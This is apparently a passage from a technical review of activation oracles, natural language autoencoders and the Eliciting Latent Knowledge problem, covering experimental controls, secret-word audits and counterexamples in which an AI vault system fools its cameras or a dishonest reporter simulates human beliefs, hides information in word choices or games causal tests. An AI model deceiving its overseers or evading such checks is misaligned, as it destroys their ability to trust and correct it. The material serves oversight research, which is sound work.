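Description length has a similar problem, because a short question in English can select an ability the oracle already has. Description length also ignores how much computation the decoder does, and an oracle can do a lot of computation for each answer. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers. If an oracle receives vectors from layer 18 after its own second layer, it has 34 layers left to process what the target model computed in 18. It also runs all its layers again for every token it writes.

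Making the oracle smaller or weaker would defeat its purpose, which is to answer questions nobody anticipated in training. Researchers therefore use controls that change the information the oracle receives. They remove the activations, replace them with text, or change what the target model has computed while keeping its text the same.

### Text inversion

Suppose the target model is given the prompt "17 × 23 =" and a researcher asks the oracle which number the model will output next. The oracle correctly answers 391. The target model may have finished the multiplication by the layer where the researcher saved the activations. But the activations may instead contain only the two numbers and the multiplication sign, in which case the oracle reconstructed the prompt and did the multiplication itself. The correct answer therefore doesn't show whether the target model had finished the multiplication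 by that layer.

The oracle may recover the prompt from the activations and infer its answer from that text, which is called text inversion. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that activations almost surely identify the prompt, so text inversion is always possible in principle. The oracle's training makes it likely, because about 600,000 of the million examples required it to produce nearby words. A human simulator, a reporter that answers as a person would after seeing the same observations, likewise substitutes its own inference for the model's.

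The target model's mistakes can help distinguish an oracle that reads out the model's result from one that does the multiplication itself. If the model is about to output 381 when the correct answer is 391, an oracle that reads out the result should answer 381, while one that multiplies correctly would answer 391. This test is weaker for an oracle than for an unrelated decoder, because the oracle is a copy of the target model and may make the same mistake when it multiplies.

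An oracle can also fail both to read out information and to compute it. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave Qwen3 models arithmetic problems to answer without writing any reasoning first, then asked the released oracles what number would come next. For problems with the answers −8369, 909, 2408 and 138, the oracle answered "the number 10" every time. Other wordings of the question produced 12 or 123456789, and the oracle failed even on 1 + 1. The researchers didn't check whether the right number was high on the oracle's list of likely answers, so the information may still have had some effect on the oracle.

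### What a decoder can answer without the activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ask whether such decoders provide any information that a reader could not get from the input text. They call information privileged if it is accessible from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

They tested two methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an untrained copy of the model, and LIT, the training method of LatentQA, fine-tunes the copy first. The questions came from benchmarks that earlier studies had used, and asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the same model the original text and the question, with no activations. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of fact, in percent:

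| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 38 | 64 |
| Ministral-8B | 61 | 27 | 68 |

The text-only model did at least as well as either method, so a high score on these benchmarks is no evidence that a decoder has extracted privileged information.

Li and colleagues then trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to perform text inversion, reconstructing text from activations. They gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model, which answered the question without seeing the activations. When the first model had the activations for every token, the two models together averaged 64%, the same as LIT. Text inversion could therefore explain LIT's results, but this experiment doesn't show that LIT works that way.

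For a test that the text alone can't pass, they created PersonaQA, which Karvonen and colleagues later rebuilt for their own experiments. Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on invented biographies and left the decoder unaware of them. In the first version, a person's attributes matched what their name suggested. In the second, Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third, even the attributes were invented. Averaging over the six attributes gives these accuracies, in percent:

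| Version | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 33 | 23 | 15 |
| Shuffled | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| Invented | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LIT was guessing the country from the name. It was right 72% of the time in the first row, twice as often as the text-only model, but only 3% of the time on the shuffled version. Its lead over the text-only model came at least partly from giving shorter answers, since only the first 20 tokens counted. Patchscopes kept some accuracy on the shuffled version, mostly for sports and board games. It produces one output for each layer and counts as correct if any of them is right, so it has many chances to guess from a short list.

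The decoder's own knowledge can also produce false successes. Li and colleagues taught the invented biographies to the decoder but not to the target model. A faithful translation of the target's activations would score zero, yet LIT averaged 27%, compared with 24% when the target model had learned the biographies too. Some of that 27% may have been guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but none of it could have come from the target model's knowledge.

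Using different models for the target and the decoder would reduce the overlap in their knowledge. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to decode Llama's activations with LIT, it averaged about 8% on the original benchmarks, compared with 64% for Llama decoding its own. They conclude that decoding across models needs more work and, more broadly, that decoders often describe their own knowledge instead of the target's and many benchmarks can't show the difference. They still consider the approach promising and suggest testing it on inputs where the target model and the decoder would respond differently.

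Jakkli and colleagues found the same overlap with real facts. Qwen3 models often deny or avoid politically sensitive facts that they have learned, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989. An oracle made from Qwen3 has learned those facts too. On nine questions, three on each of three such topics, the oracle detected censorship five times with the activations and seven times without them. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that oracle training had partly undone the model's censorship. The workshop version of their study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), recommends always running the oracle without activations as a control.

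### Same words, different context

A stricter control keeps the probed tokens the same and changes only what the target model has computed. Jakkli and colleagues wrote logic and arithmetic puzzles in two versions, one of which omitted a necessary fact. They took 54 phrases from the target model's solutions, such as "That means we only need to", that gave no clue whether a fact was missing. They then inserted the phrases from the complete version into the solutions for the incomplete one, so the same tokens had different activations.

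The oracle reported missing information for 59% of the phrases in the complete version and 57% after the switch. Its verdict was the same in both cases for 53 of the 54 phrases, and it never identified what was missing. These results suggest that it responded almost entirely to the words of the phrase.

They also studied backtracking, in which a model interrupts its reasoning to reconsider. They edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases so that the model would backtrack for a new reason, but kept the probed tokens the same. The oracle gave the new reason in eight of the 15 cases, each time by repeating a word from just before those tokens. An activation contains traces of earlier text, so the oracle could have recovered the word without detecting why the model was uncertain. Keeping the probed tokens identical therefore tests whether an oracle uses context, but not whether it uses the target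 model's conclusions about that context.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training to address these problems. They had another language model split the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that part. They also trained the oracle on text the target model had written, gave it vectors from five neighbouring layers and doubled the strength of the injection.

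Bauer and colleagues measured the results with AObench, a suite of eleven evaluations. Some reuse the secret words, PersonaQA and the puzzles with missing information. Others measure whether the oracle's answers are specific and whether it identifies the right subject area. One compares its answers for identical tokens from different contexts. The average score, where zero is chance, rose from 0.244 with the original training method to 0.435 with the new one. The better questions alone raised it to 0.310. Bauer and colleagues report a significant improvement on the identical-token test, but describe the overall gains in capability as marginal and the gains in ease of use as substantial.

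Some of the earlier failures depended on how the answers were scored. One AObench task asks whether the target model has changed its answer to please the user. Jakkli and colleagues found an AUROC of at most 0.60 on such a task, where 0.5 is chance. Bauer and colleagues noticed that the oracle usually answered "No" regardless of the question, so the original oracle's answers were right 50% of the time. However, the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83.

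Text inversion could still contribute to that result. In the version Jakkli and colleagues tested, the target model argued for a different answer after the user's hint, so its written reasoning differed between the two cases even though it never mentioned the user. A decoder could therefore do better than chance by reconstructing the argument and finding it weak.

### Secrets in the target model's weights

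The secret-word test combines several of these controls. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) gave the same 100 prompts to 20 target models, each with a different secret word. Reconstructing the text doesn't help the oracle, because the text is the same for every secret word. The oracle's own knowledge doesn't help either, because the target model learned the secret only in fine-tuning. Without activations, no oracle could be right more than one time in 20. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles, built from Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The oracles' free-form answers were right between 22% and 43% of the time.

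The score for an individual word can still be misleading. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related method that puts the difference between two models' activations into words. As a control, it counts how often the descriptions mention a secret word that belongs to another model. On Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with other secrets, so its appearance is weak evidence that it is the model's secret. Most of the other words rarely appeared in descriptions of the wrong model.

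The choice of activations also matters. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, took them from the target model's replies instead of its prompts. When the reply was a hint, the oracle named the secret word 93% of the time on models that had learned to cooperate with the guessing game. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the oracle could have reconstructed the hint and guessed the word from it. But the oracle also did well at recovering the word when the model had to write uninformative text.

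These controls show that the information came from the target model, but not how much the oracle inferred from it. For example, a model that hides "blue" might have activations related to the sky and the sea, from which the oracle infers the word. Bersia and Gaintseva tested this possibility with a simple decoder that subtracted the original model's average activations from those of the fine-tuned model and applied the model's output layer to the difference. For cooperative models that were giving hints, the secret word ranked near the top of the vocabulary, so it was easy to extract without an oracle's inference. For models that had learned to refuse, the word was much harder to find this way in some settings.

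Fine-tuning a model to keep one secret may also leave an unusually clear trace. Jakkli and colleagues found that an oracle could detect a small artificial push towards pirate speech before it visibly changed the text. They suggest that oracles may do well on specially fine-tuned models for a similar reason. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by mixing in ordinary conversations, which made up 90% of the fine-tuning data for the secret-word models. But success in this test doesn't show that an oracle can find what an ordinary model has computed partway through a problem.

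### Oracles that fail to name what they contain

An oracle's failure to mention something can't show that it is missing from the target's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on activations from models that already had a secret, as an auditor might do with a suspicious model whose original version is unavailable. One might expect such an oracle to become a specialist in its own model's secret. They compared it with an oracle trained on the original model and with oracles trained on models that had other secrets. The table shows how often each named the secret word or something close to it, in percent, for cooperative models whose fine-tuning included only the guessing game:

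| Oracle's training activations came from | Exact word | Word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94 | 99 |
| Models with a different secret | 71 | 86 |
| A model with the same secret | 35 | 51 |

Training on the same secret made the oracle worse at naming it. Bersia and Gaintseva then trained a probe on the oracle's own activations at layer 33, and it identified the word far better than chance. The probe may have partly recognised which fine-tuned model the activations came from, a problem they acknowledge for similar probes on the target models. They got stronger evidence by removing the changes that oracle training had made to layers 18 to 23, after which the oracle gave the secret word a higher probability. The information had reached the oracle, but training had changed how the oracle used it in its answer.

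A post on LessWrong reports the same problem with two models that had unusual behaviours instead of secret words. Oracles trained from these models rarely identified the behaviour. The post points out that some unwanted behaviours emerge during a model's initial training, so there may be no clean version to build an oracle from.

Even an oracle trained on the original model may contain more than it expresses. Torrielli and colleagues compared free answers with a forced choice, in which they calculated the probability that the oracle gave to each of the 20 candidate words and took the highest. They also used AUROC to measure how well the oracle's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones:

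| Oracle | Free answer: % right | Forced choice: % right | AUROC, number the oracle writes | AUROC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41 | 65 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23 | 53 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 59 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43 | 55 | 0.53 | 0.96 |

Almost all the wrong free answers were words outside the list, such as "secret" or "password", which the oracle had often copied from the question. Forced choice, which excludes those words, found the right answer in a third to a half of these cases. It works only if the auditor can list the possible secrets in advance, which auditors can rarely do for a hidden objective.

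### Invented details and misplaced confidence

Karvonen and colleagues never trained their oracles to express uncertainty, and they warn that an oracle will often answer even when its confidence is low. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence doesn't help. Torrielli and colleagues asked for ratings from 0 to 100, and the oracle for Gemma-2-9B answered "100" almost every time. The oracle for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher ratings on average to its wrong answers than to its right ones.

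If there is no list of candidates, they recommend asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer comes up. In one example from Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle rated both a right and a wrong answer at 100%, while the agreement between samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Bauer and colleagues' oracle named the secret word from a single token's activation 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the 19.4% of cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of the answers were right.

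However, calibration doesn't show whether an oracle reads an answer from the activations or infers it. An oracle that reconstructs a text and reasons well about it would also give consistent answers when it was right. Consistency is evidence about the target model only in tests such as the secret-word task, where the answer can't be inferred from the text.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, try to make errors easier to trace by separating reconstruction from question answering. One model reconstructs the source text from a single activation without access to any question. A second, frozen model answers questions from that reconstruction alone. If an answer is wrong, a person can check whether the reconstruction already contained the mistake. They trained the first model to prefer reconstructions that preserved the main idea, the details, and the names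 and numbers.

On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the new method scored 0.59 on questions about the main idea and 0.62 on questions about details, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for an activation oracle. On clinical summaries, it invented patient names far less often than decoders trained to answer questions directly. However, the same language model supplied the training rewards and judged the main results, which may have favoured the new method.

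The method is a deliberate form of text inversion. Its results suggest that questions about what a text contains can be answered without a decoder that works directly from activations. But the second model receives only text, so it can recover a conclusion that the target model reached only if the reconstruction happens to contain it.

A natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a false description can still contain enough information to identify the activation.

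*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on 40 conversations. A scoring model picked the true description over eight descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was an equally fluent description of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, the model picked the true one only 56% to 64% of the time. The descriptions therefore carried plenty of information about the conversation, but not in a form that let the scoring model reliably tell true claims from false ones.

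Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training for reconstruction made descriptions more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also added unsupported details. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, trains descriptions to match the whole range of activations that fit them instead of a single one. It kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

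### Auditing altered models and monitoring ordinary ones

The secret-word results support using oracles to audit a model whose weights have changed. The oracle can extract information that was in neither the prompt nor its own training data, although it often fails and may have blind spots. Evidence that oracles can monitor the reasoning of an ordinary model is much weaker.

The best evidence for it comes from backtracking. When Bauer and colleagues gave the original oracle only the last activation, its explanations of why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack scored 1.26 out of 5. With activations for the last 50 tokens, they scored 2.10, better than Qwen3-8B's own explanations when it read the full text. But the oracle had an advantage in that comparison, because it was trained to answer such questions and the ordinary model wasn't.

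Bauer and colleagues ran a fairer baseline early in their project. They trained a copy of the model on the same questions as the oracle, but gave it the text that produced the activations instead of the activations themselves. The copy performed about as well as the oracle, though they consider the run too uncertain to count as strong evidence. This baseline is hard to beat because the copy computes much the same activations when it processes the text.

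If the result holds up, an oracle would have no advantage over a copy trained to read only the text when monitoring an ordinary model. The oracle could still show whether a particular activation contains a piece of information, which the text-only copy can't. It would also still be useful for a model with altered weights, because a copy without the alteration wouldn't compute the same activations from the text.

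## Reporters that translate and reporters that infer

Researchers could check activation oracles against answers they already knew, or against secrets they had taught the target model. Neither check helps when a model has worked out something that no person can verify. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) looks for a way to train a model to report such things honestly. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

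### The vault and the diamond

Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault in which an AI system guards a diamond. The vault has many sensors, and many devices that the system can combine to stop a thief. The core of the system is a predictor that takes what a camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show if the vault carried them out. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and another model learns to predict their judgments. The system then searches many sequences of actions and carries out one that should lead to a good-looking video.

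People can't follow the more complicated sequences. One might end with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of the untouched room. The video would look fine, so the search might choose that sequence. Extra cameras would make this less likely, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even if the system can find plans that fool every sensor.

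The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict what the camera will show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second component that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on cases they fully understand, such as videos from when a much weaker AI ran the vault, and would then rely on it in cases they don't understand.

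### Two reporters with the same training score

As a concrete example, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor uses a Bayes net, which is a set of variables, or nodes, with arrows that show which ones depend on which. One node might hold the voltage on a wire, and another might hold whether a door is open. The predictor fills in the nodes for the actions and the first part of the video, then calculates probabilities for all the others, including the rest of the video. People in this example also reason with a Bayes net, but theirs has different nodes. Real networks are messier, but they think it would be odd for an honest reporter to work on those and fail on this example.

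A direct translator converts the predictor's nodes into the human ones. Suppose people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The predictor instead has one node for each position (x, y, z), which holds whatever is at that position. The translator loops over the positions until it finds the diamond, then works out which of the three categories that position is in.

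A human simulator uses only the actions, the first part of the video and the predictor's forecast of the rest to calculate what a person would conclude. If a robber leaves a perfect fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

The two reporters agree on every training question, because people only labelled cases in which they could tell what had happened. Both reporters therefore have the same loss, so the labels don't favour the translator. A labelling mistake favours the simulator, because only the simulator can reproduce it. Christiano and colleagues think people could make such mistakes rare enough, for instance by penalising only answers they are confident are wrong. They concentrate on how to get the translator even when every label is correct.

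They treat the search for a method as a game. A "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible predictor for which that training would produce the simulator. A single plausible case defeats the proposal, even if it is unlikely to arise. A defeated method is therefore not guaranteed to work, but it may still work on real systems. Christiano put the chance that some method works in every case at perhaps 50%.

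### Labels from people who know more

The simulator is wrong whenever a person watching the video would be wrong, so one remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more. A human operator could run the vault, try to fool other people and then label the result. Suppose the camera has 100 possible software flaws and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who considers only flaws 12, 90 and 17 would believe that nothing had happened. A translator would answer correctly, unlike a reporter that copied this observer.

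But the operator and the observer understand the same kinds of thing. A more thorough simulator could check all 100 flaws and match the operator's labels, but it would still fail if the AI exploited a fact about transistors that no person knows.

AI assistants could teach people more, but Christiano and colleagues see no guarantee that people would learn everything the predictor has learned. Gradient descent might find accurate ways to predict the world far more efficiently than any process could explain them to people. The remaining option is to have people adopt the best predictive model that gradient descent can find. This model might have no node for "diamond", and people who reasoned with it would again need a translator to learn where the diamond was.

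### Penalising complexity

When both reporters answer every training question correctly, the labels can't distinguish them, but training could penalise some property that the simulator has and the translator lacks. Even a small penalty would then favour the translator.

The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only needs a conversion for each human concept. Penalising the number of bits needed to describe the reporter should therefore favour the translator. This penalty uses description length to choose a decoder rather than to score a set of activations.

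The counterexample is a very large predictor. As the predictor grows, the translator's description can keep getting longer, while the simulator's stays the same length because it depends only on how people think. For example, a translator that reports how many people are in a room can have a short description if the predictor tracks solid objects. If the predictor tracks molecules, atoms or physical fields, the description has to specify which arrangements of them count as a person. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the description in this example can't keep growing forever, because the physical world has finite complexity, but they expect other mismatches to have a similar effect.

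Christiano and colleagues work out one case in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and explain the changes by objects that sit still, flicker or move in a straight line. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object. If one kind of moving object had a million cells, describing its pattern could take up to a million bits, while the rule that it moves right at a constant speed would take a few dozen. If the human rules grow more slowly than the patterns, as they assume, the simulator eventually has the shorter description.

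### An answer spread over the whole room

The loop over positions is different, because its description stays short however many positions there are, and only its running time grows. A penalty on running time seems a natural fix for the growing descriptions. The simulator must reason through a whole human model to answer even one question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has found if the answer has a node of its own.

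Suppose the room measures 10 by 10 by 3 metres, and the predictor divides it into equal cubes and keeps a node for each one. To answer whether the diamond is in the room, the translator uses ten operations per cube, so it needs more operations as the cubes get smaller. The simulator reasons about the video as a person would, which takes 10¹⁰ operations whatever the size of the cubes. These operation counts are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

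| Side of each cube | Cubes in the room | Translator's operations | Simulator's operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 3 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ | 10¹⁰ |
| 1 cm | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ |
| 1 mm | 3 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹² | 10¹⁰ |

The translator and the simulator need the same amount of computation at a billion cubes, each about 6.7 mm across. With larger cubes, a limit on computation can allow the translator and rule out the simulator, as a limit of 5 × 10⁹ operations does at 1 cm. At 1 mm, no limit can do this, because any limit high enough for the translator is also high enough for the simulator. A penalty proportional to running time also fails at 1 mm. Both reporters answer the training questions correctly, so training picks the simulator, which needs 300 times less computation but is wrong about the fake diamond.

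A cleverer translator could start with the cubes on the pedestal and stop if it found the diamond there. This works if the predictor always stores the same fact in the same place. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on a 2022 contest for solutions, gives a reason to doubt that it will. A predictor might store its conclusions as a list of statements in an internal language, and the place of each statement could depend on which facts the predictor detected first. A reporter that reads only a fixed part of the activations might then find nothing useful there.

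An honest reporter might also have to find and combine several statements. For example, the statements could be that object 7 is on the pedestal, that object 7 entered the room in a bag, and that the diamond is object 4. None of them describes a theft, but together they imply that the diamond on the pedestal is a fake. A linear probe would fail here because it applies the same weights to the activations for every input.

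Honest translation can therefore take a lot of computation, which makes it more than reading out in the earlier sense. The simulator also does a lot of computation, but it works from the predicted video, while the translator works from the predictor's account of the room. Limits on a decoder's complexity or running time don't measure this difference. The work-saved test doesn't settle it either, because that test compares ways of reaching the same answer, and the simulator takes less computation because it answers an easier question.

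### Reusing the predictor's inference

The weakest assumption in this comparison is that the computation the simulator needs stays the same as the predictor grows. People can't list every possible explanation of what they see, and exact inference in a realistic model of the world would take far too long, as breaking a good cipher does, so the simulator has to make these inferences as well as it can. The translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done, and the amount it can reuse may grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues say this could give the translator a lasting advantage.

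The translator gets that advantage only if the training questions are hard for the simulator. Suppose a camera fails only if someone exploits the right combination of its 100 flaws, and checking a combination takes a million operations. Checking all 161,700 combinations of three flaws would take about 1.6 × 10¹¹ operations, which is still fewer than the loop over 1 mm cubes takes. Checking all of the roughly 3.9 million combinations of four flaws would take about 3.9 × 10¹² operations, which is more than the loop takes. With enough such questions in the training data, a penalty on running time would favour the translator again.

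These questions have to meet three conditions. Someone must know the right answer, as an operator who planned the attack would. The predictor must also have worked it out, which rules out encrypted messages, since it probably couldn't decrypt them either. And the simulator must have no shortcut, such as a quick way to rule out most combinations. Christiano and colleagues couldn't show that a suitable set of questions exists, but they found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones. They would also accept a reporter that translated only part of the time, because a method that made translation useful at all would have solved what they see as the hardest part.

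The simulator could also need more computation because, as the Alignment Research Center uses the term, it imitates people who have had as much help from AI as possible, not a single person watching a video. Such a simulator might be very slow, or it might be right about everything, but the Alignment Research Center says nobody has an argument that shows either. There may be a limit to how long a description of the best human science can get, while inference within it could keep getting harder, so penalising running time is more promising than penalising complexity.

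Christiano has also suggested that if a predictor's knowledge consists only of what it uses to make good predictions, the translator may never have to be more complex than the relevant part of the predictor, plus a fixed amount that depends on how people think. It might need as little as 0.1% of the predictor's complexity. An honest reporter would then add little to the resources needed to build the system, as Christiano and colleagues want.

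However, training might still not find the honest reporter. If the translator takes 0.1% as many operations as the predictor, and the simulator takes a fixed 10¹⁰, the translator takes more operations than the simulator once the predictor takes more than 10¹³. A time penalty then favors the simulator, even though the translator adds only 0.1% to the predictor's computation. The bound keeps the translator's computation from growing out of proportion to the predictor's, but the translator's computation only has to keep growing to exceed the simulator's fixed amount.

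### What counts as knowing

Christiano's bound depends on what it means for a predictor to know something. The 2021 report has no formal definition. It gives a set of criteria that together make a strong case that a model gave answer A although it knew that A′ was better. The criteria aren't strictly necessary conditions. If Z is the fact in question, they are roughly as follows:

- The question is clearly about something in the world, and A and A′ are very different answers.
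- Z has observable effects, which people roughly understand.
- The model can predict how people use the relevant words. If it helped to lower the loss, the model would answer correctly in cases where people could work out Z.
- The best output on the model's original task depends on Z.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably goes together with Z, and this correlation causes the model to have a lower loss.
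- On the input in question, the model's output has a much lower loss than it would if A were the better answer, and this is because of the same feature.

The causal requirement is stricter than a test of whether a probe can predict Z. It resembles the condition Geiger and colleagues adopted, that a system must use the information it represents. In the earlier example of agreement errors, an MLP probe detected every mismatch, but no feature of the network's own computation both tracked the mismatch and lowered the network's loss, so by these criteria the network didn't know the sentence was wrong.

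The criteria don't require Z to have a single node. A predictor that keeps a value for every position can satisfy them if its record of where the diamond is makes its video forecasts more accurate. It then knows that the diamond is gone, although someone still has to run the loop to put this into human terms. A chess network that stores only the positions of the pieces doesn't satisfy the criteria if its task never depends on who can force a win. Its activations determine the winner, but the network doesn't know who it is, so a program that finds the winner by searching all continuations is not translating.

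Some cases between these two are hard to judge. A model that predicts moves might do slightly better because it roughly estimates who is winning, without having worked out whether a win is certain. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside because every method they had considered fails even in cases where they think the model clearly knew the answer. This is reasonable when looking for counterexamples, but an auditor would also need to know whether a particular model's failure to mention something was dishonest.

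### Penalising dependence on late variables

Another proposal relies on the predictor computing its forecast of the video last. The simulator needs that forecast, while the translator needs only the nodes that describe the room, which the predictor computes earlier. The penalty therefore counts all the computation required to produce the activations that the reporter uses. It also counts the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could take the earliest activations and redo the rest of the predictor's work.

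Suppose the predictor predicts the future in 100 steps. A robber puts a screen in front of the camera at step 20 and takes the diamond at step 60. At step 90 the screen tears, and the camera shows an empty pedestal. The translator can answer after step 60. The simulator has to wait until at least step 90 to determine whether a person would notice anything, so the penalty favours the translator.

The result changes if the robber is competent. Suppose the screen can't tear, and the robber will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. After step 20, it isn't yet certain that the robber will steal the diamond, but it is certain that no one watching will believe it is gone. A reporter could save computation by stopping as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. This rule never gives a wrong answer in training, where people's beliefs match the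 facts. If the rule ever saves computation in training, training will favor it over the translator. In the robber's case, the reporter stops at step 20 and reports that the diamond is safe.

The penalty thus replaces the simple simulator with a reporter that looks for the earliest proof of either claim. Christiano and colleagues consider this some progress. Such a reporter might contain a translator, and people could remove the other parts if they could identify them.

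### Reporters that fit many predictors

A translator is specific to one predictor. If it tests whether nodes 38 and 187 are equal, its answers will be nonsense for another predictor that uses those nodes for something else. A simulator, however, works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors.

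A simulator could escape this penalty by memorising a description of its own predictor, checking a few details against it before each answer, and giving nonsense if they didn't match. The description would be long for a complicated predictor, so the translator might then win. But a huge predictor can have a short description. A model of every atom in the vault, for example, could apply the same few laws everywhere, as the Game of Life does. That model would still need a description of the starting state, including the people involved. Christiano and colleagues say the question is partly open because this description could be long.

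They also consider checking whether a reporter's answers fit together across many inputs. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops the theft, and people think the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the theft and a 1% chance of hiding it from the camera. Some harmless-looking action, such as reading one memory location repeatedly, raises the chance of hiding the theft to 49%. The predictor accounts for this and predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. People don't know about the connection, so they would expect the diamond to look safe only 2% of the time.

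The simulator starts from the predicted video. When the diamond looks safe, it treats a hidden theft and a successful defence as equally likely, as a person would. Over many inputs, it reports each about 25% of the time, but hardly ever both together. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The translator reports a hidden theft 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the time, with no such pattern. People could penalise the simulator's suspicious pattern without knowing why the action matters.

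A dishonest reporter could add a correction that reversed the pattern, but it would first have to determine in which direction people's expectations were wrong. It could do this by running the predictor many times, which would take a lot of compute. But a model only twice the size of the human one might be good enough, and would use almost no compute compared with a predictor 10¹² times the size. Christiano and colleagues think there is probably always some way to cheat, but they call this argument far from watertight.

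### What the contest found

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new training methods. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* describes the contest as mainly a way for the center to find people to hire. The center received 197 entries and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, totalling $274,000. It gave prizes to methods that avoided all the counterexamples published so far, so a prize didn't mean the problem was solved. The organisers had already considered most of the submitted approaches.

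Several entries started from the fact that the simulator gives the same answer in two worlds that produce the same video, such as one where the diamond is safe and one where a hacked camera only makes it look safe. The translator gives different answers in those two worlds, so training could reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's activations.

The center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the activations as a random seed. Suppose a person who saw the video would put the chance of a hacked camera at 10%. The reporter converts the activations into an arbitrary number between 0 and 1, and reports hacking if the number is below 0.1. Its answers vary between worlds with the same video and look plausible to people, but they have nothing to do with whether the camera was hacked. In training, people are sure of the answers, so the random number makes no difference and the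 reporter gets every question right. Showing that a reporter's answers depend on the activations therefore doesn't show that it is translating them.

A more popular idea was to reward answers that help another AI, for instance one that has to reconstruct the predictor's activations. Random answers would be much less useful for this. But a reporter could hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Restricting the answers to a few fixed options and checking them for consistency makes this harder. The center could still imagine worlds in which enough unconstrained details remained to encode information, but only by making a further pessimistic assumption, so it gave these entries prizes.

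One prize-winning proposal tests a reporter by changing the predictor's activations. People choose a question and an answer different from the one the reporter gave, and an algorithm finds the smallest change that makes the reporter give the new answer. The predictor then recalculates everything that depends on the changed activations, and people judge whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. If the reporter is a true translator, a change that makes it say the diamond is gone should also change its answers about the alarm and the thief.

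This test is reliable if each answer depends on a few fixed nodes. Otherwise, a dishonest reporter could treat one part of the activations as a signal. When that part looked normal, the reporter would simulate a person. When someone had altered it, the reporter would decode the alteration to find which answer people wanted to change, then answer as a person would if told to imagine that change. Altering the signal is a smaller change than altering the whole account of the room, so the algorithm would select it, and every follow-up answer would make sense. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps could pass causal tests in a similar way.

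Other entries proposed training a series of reporters alongside predictors of increasing size. In the room example, the first predictor would use 10 cm cubes, where translation takes little computation. Each later reporter would be penalized only for its differences from the previous one, so switching to simulation might never lower the penalty, even once simulation took less computation overall than translation.

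The center objects that a predictor may not develop gradually. A Game of Life predictor could start by tracking moving objects and later add a separate method that tracks cells, giving it little weight at first. The translator would need a complete set of new conversions for the cells as soon as this method appeared. If these took more bits than a model of human reasoning, the smallest update would be to simulate a person for whatever the new method worked out. The resulting reporter would translate some of the predictor's conclusions and simulate a person's answers about the rest.

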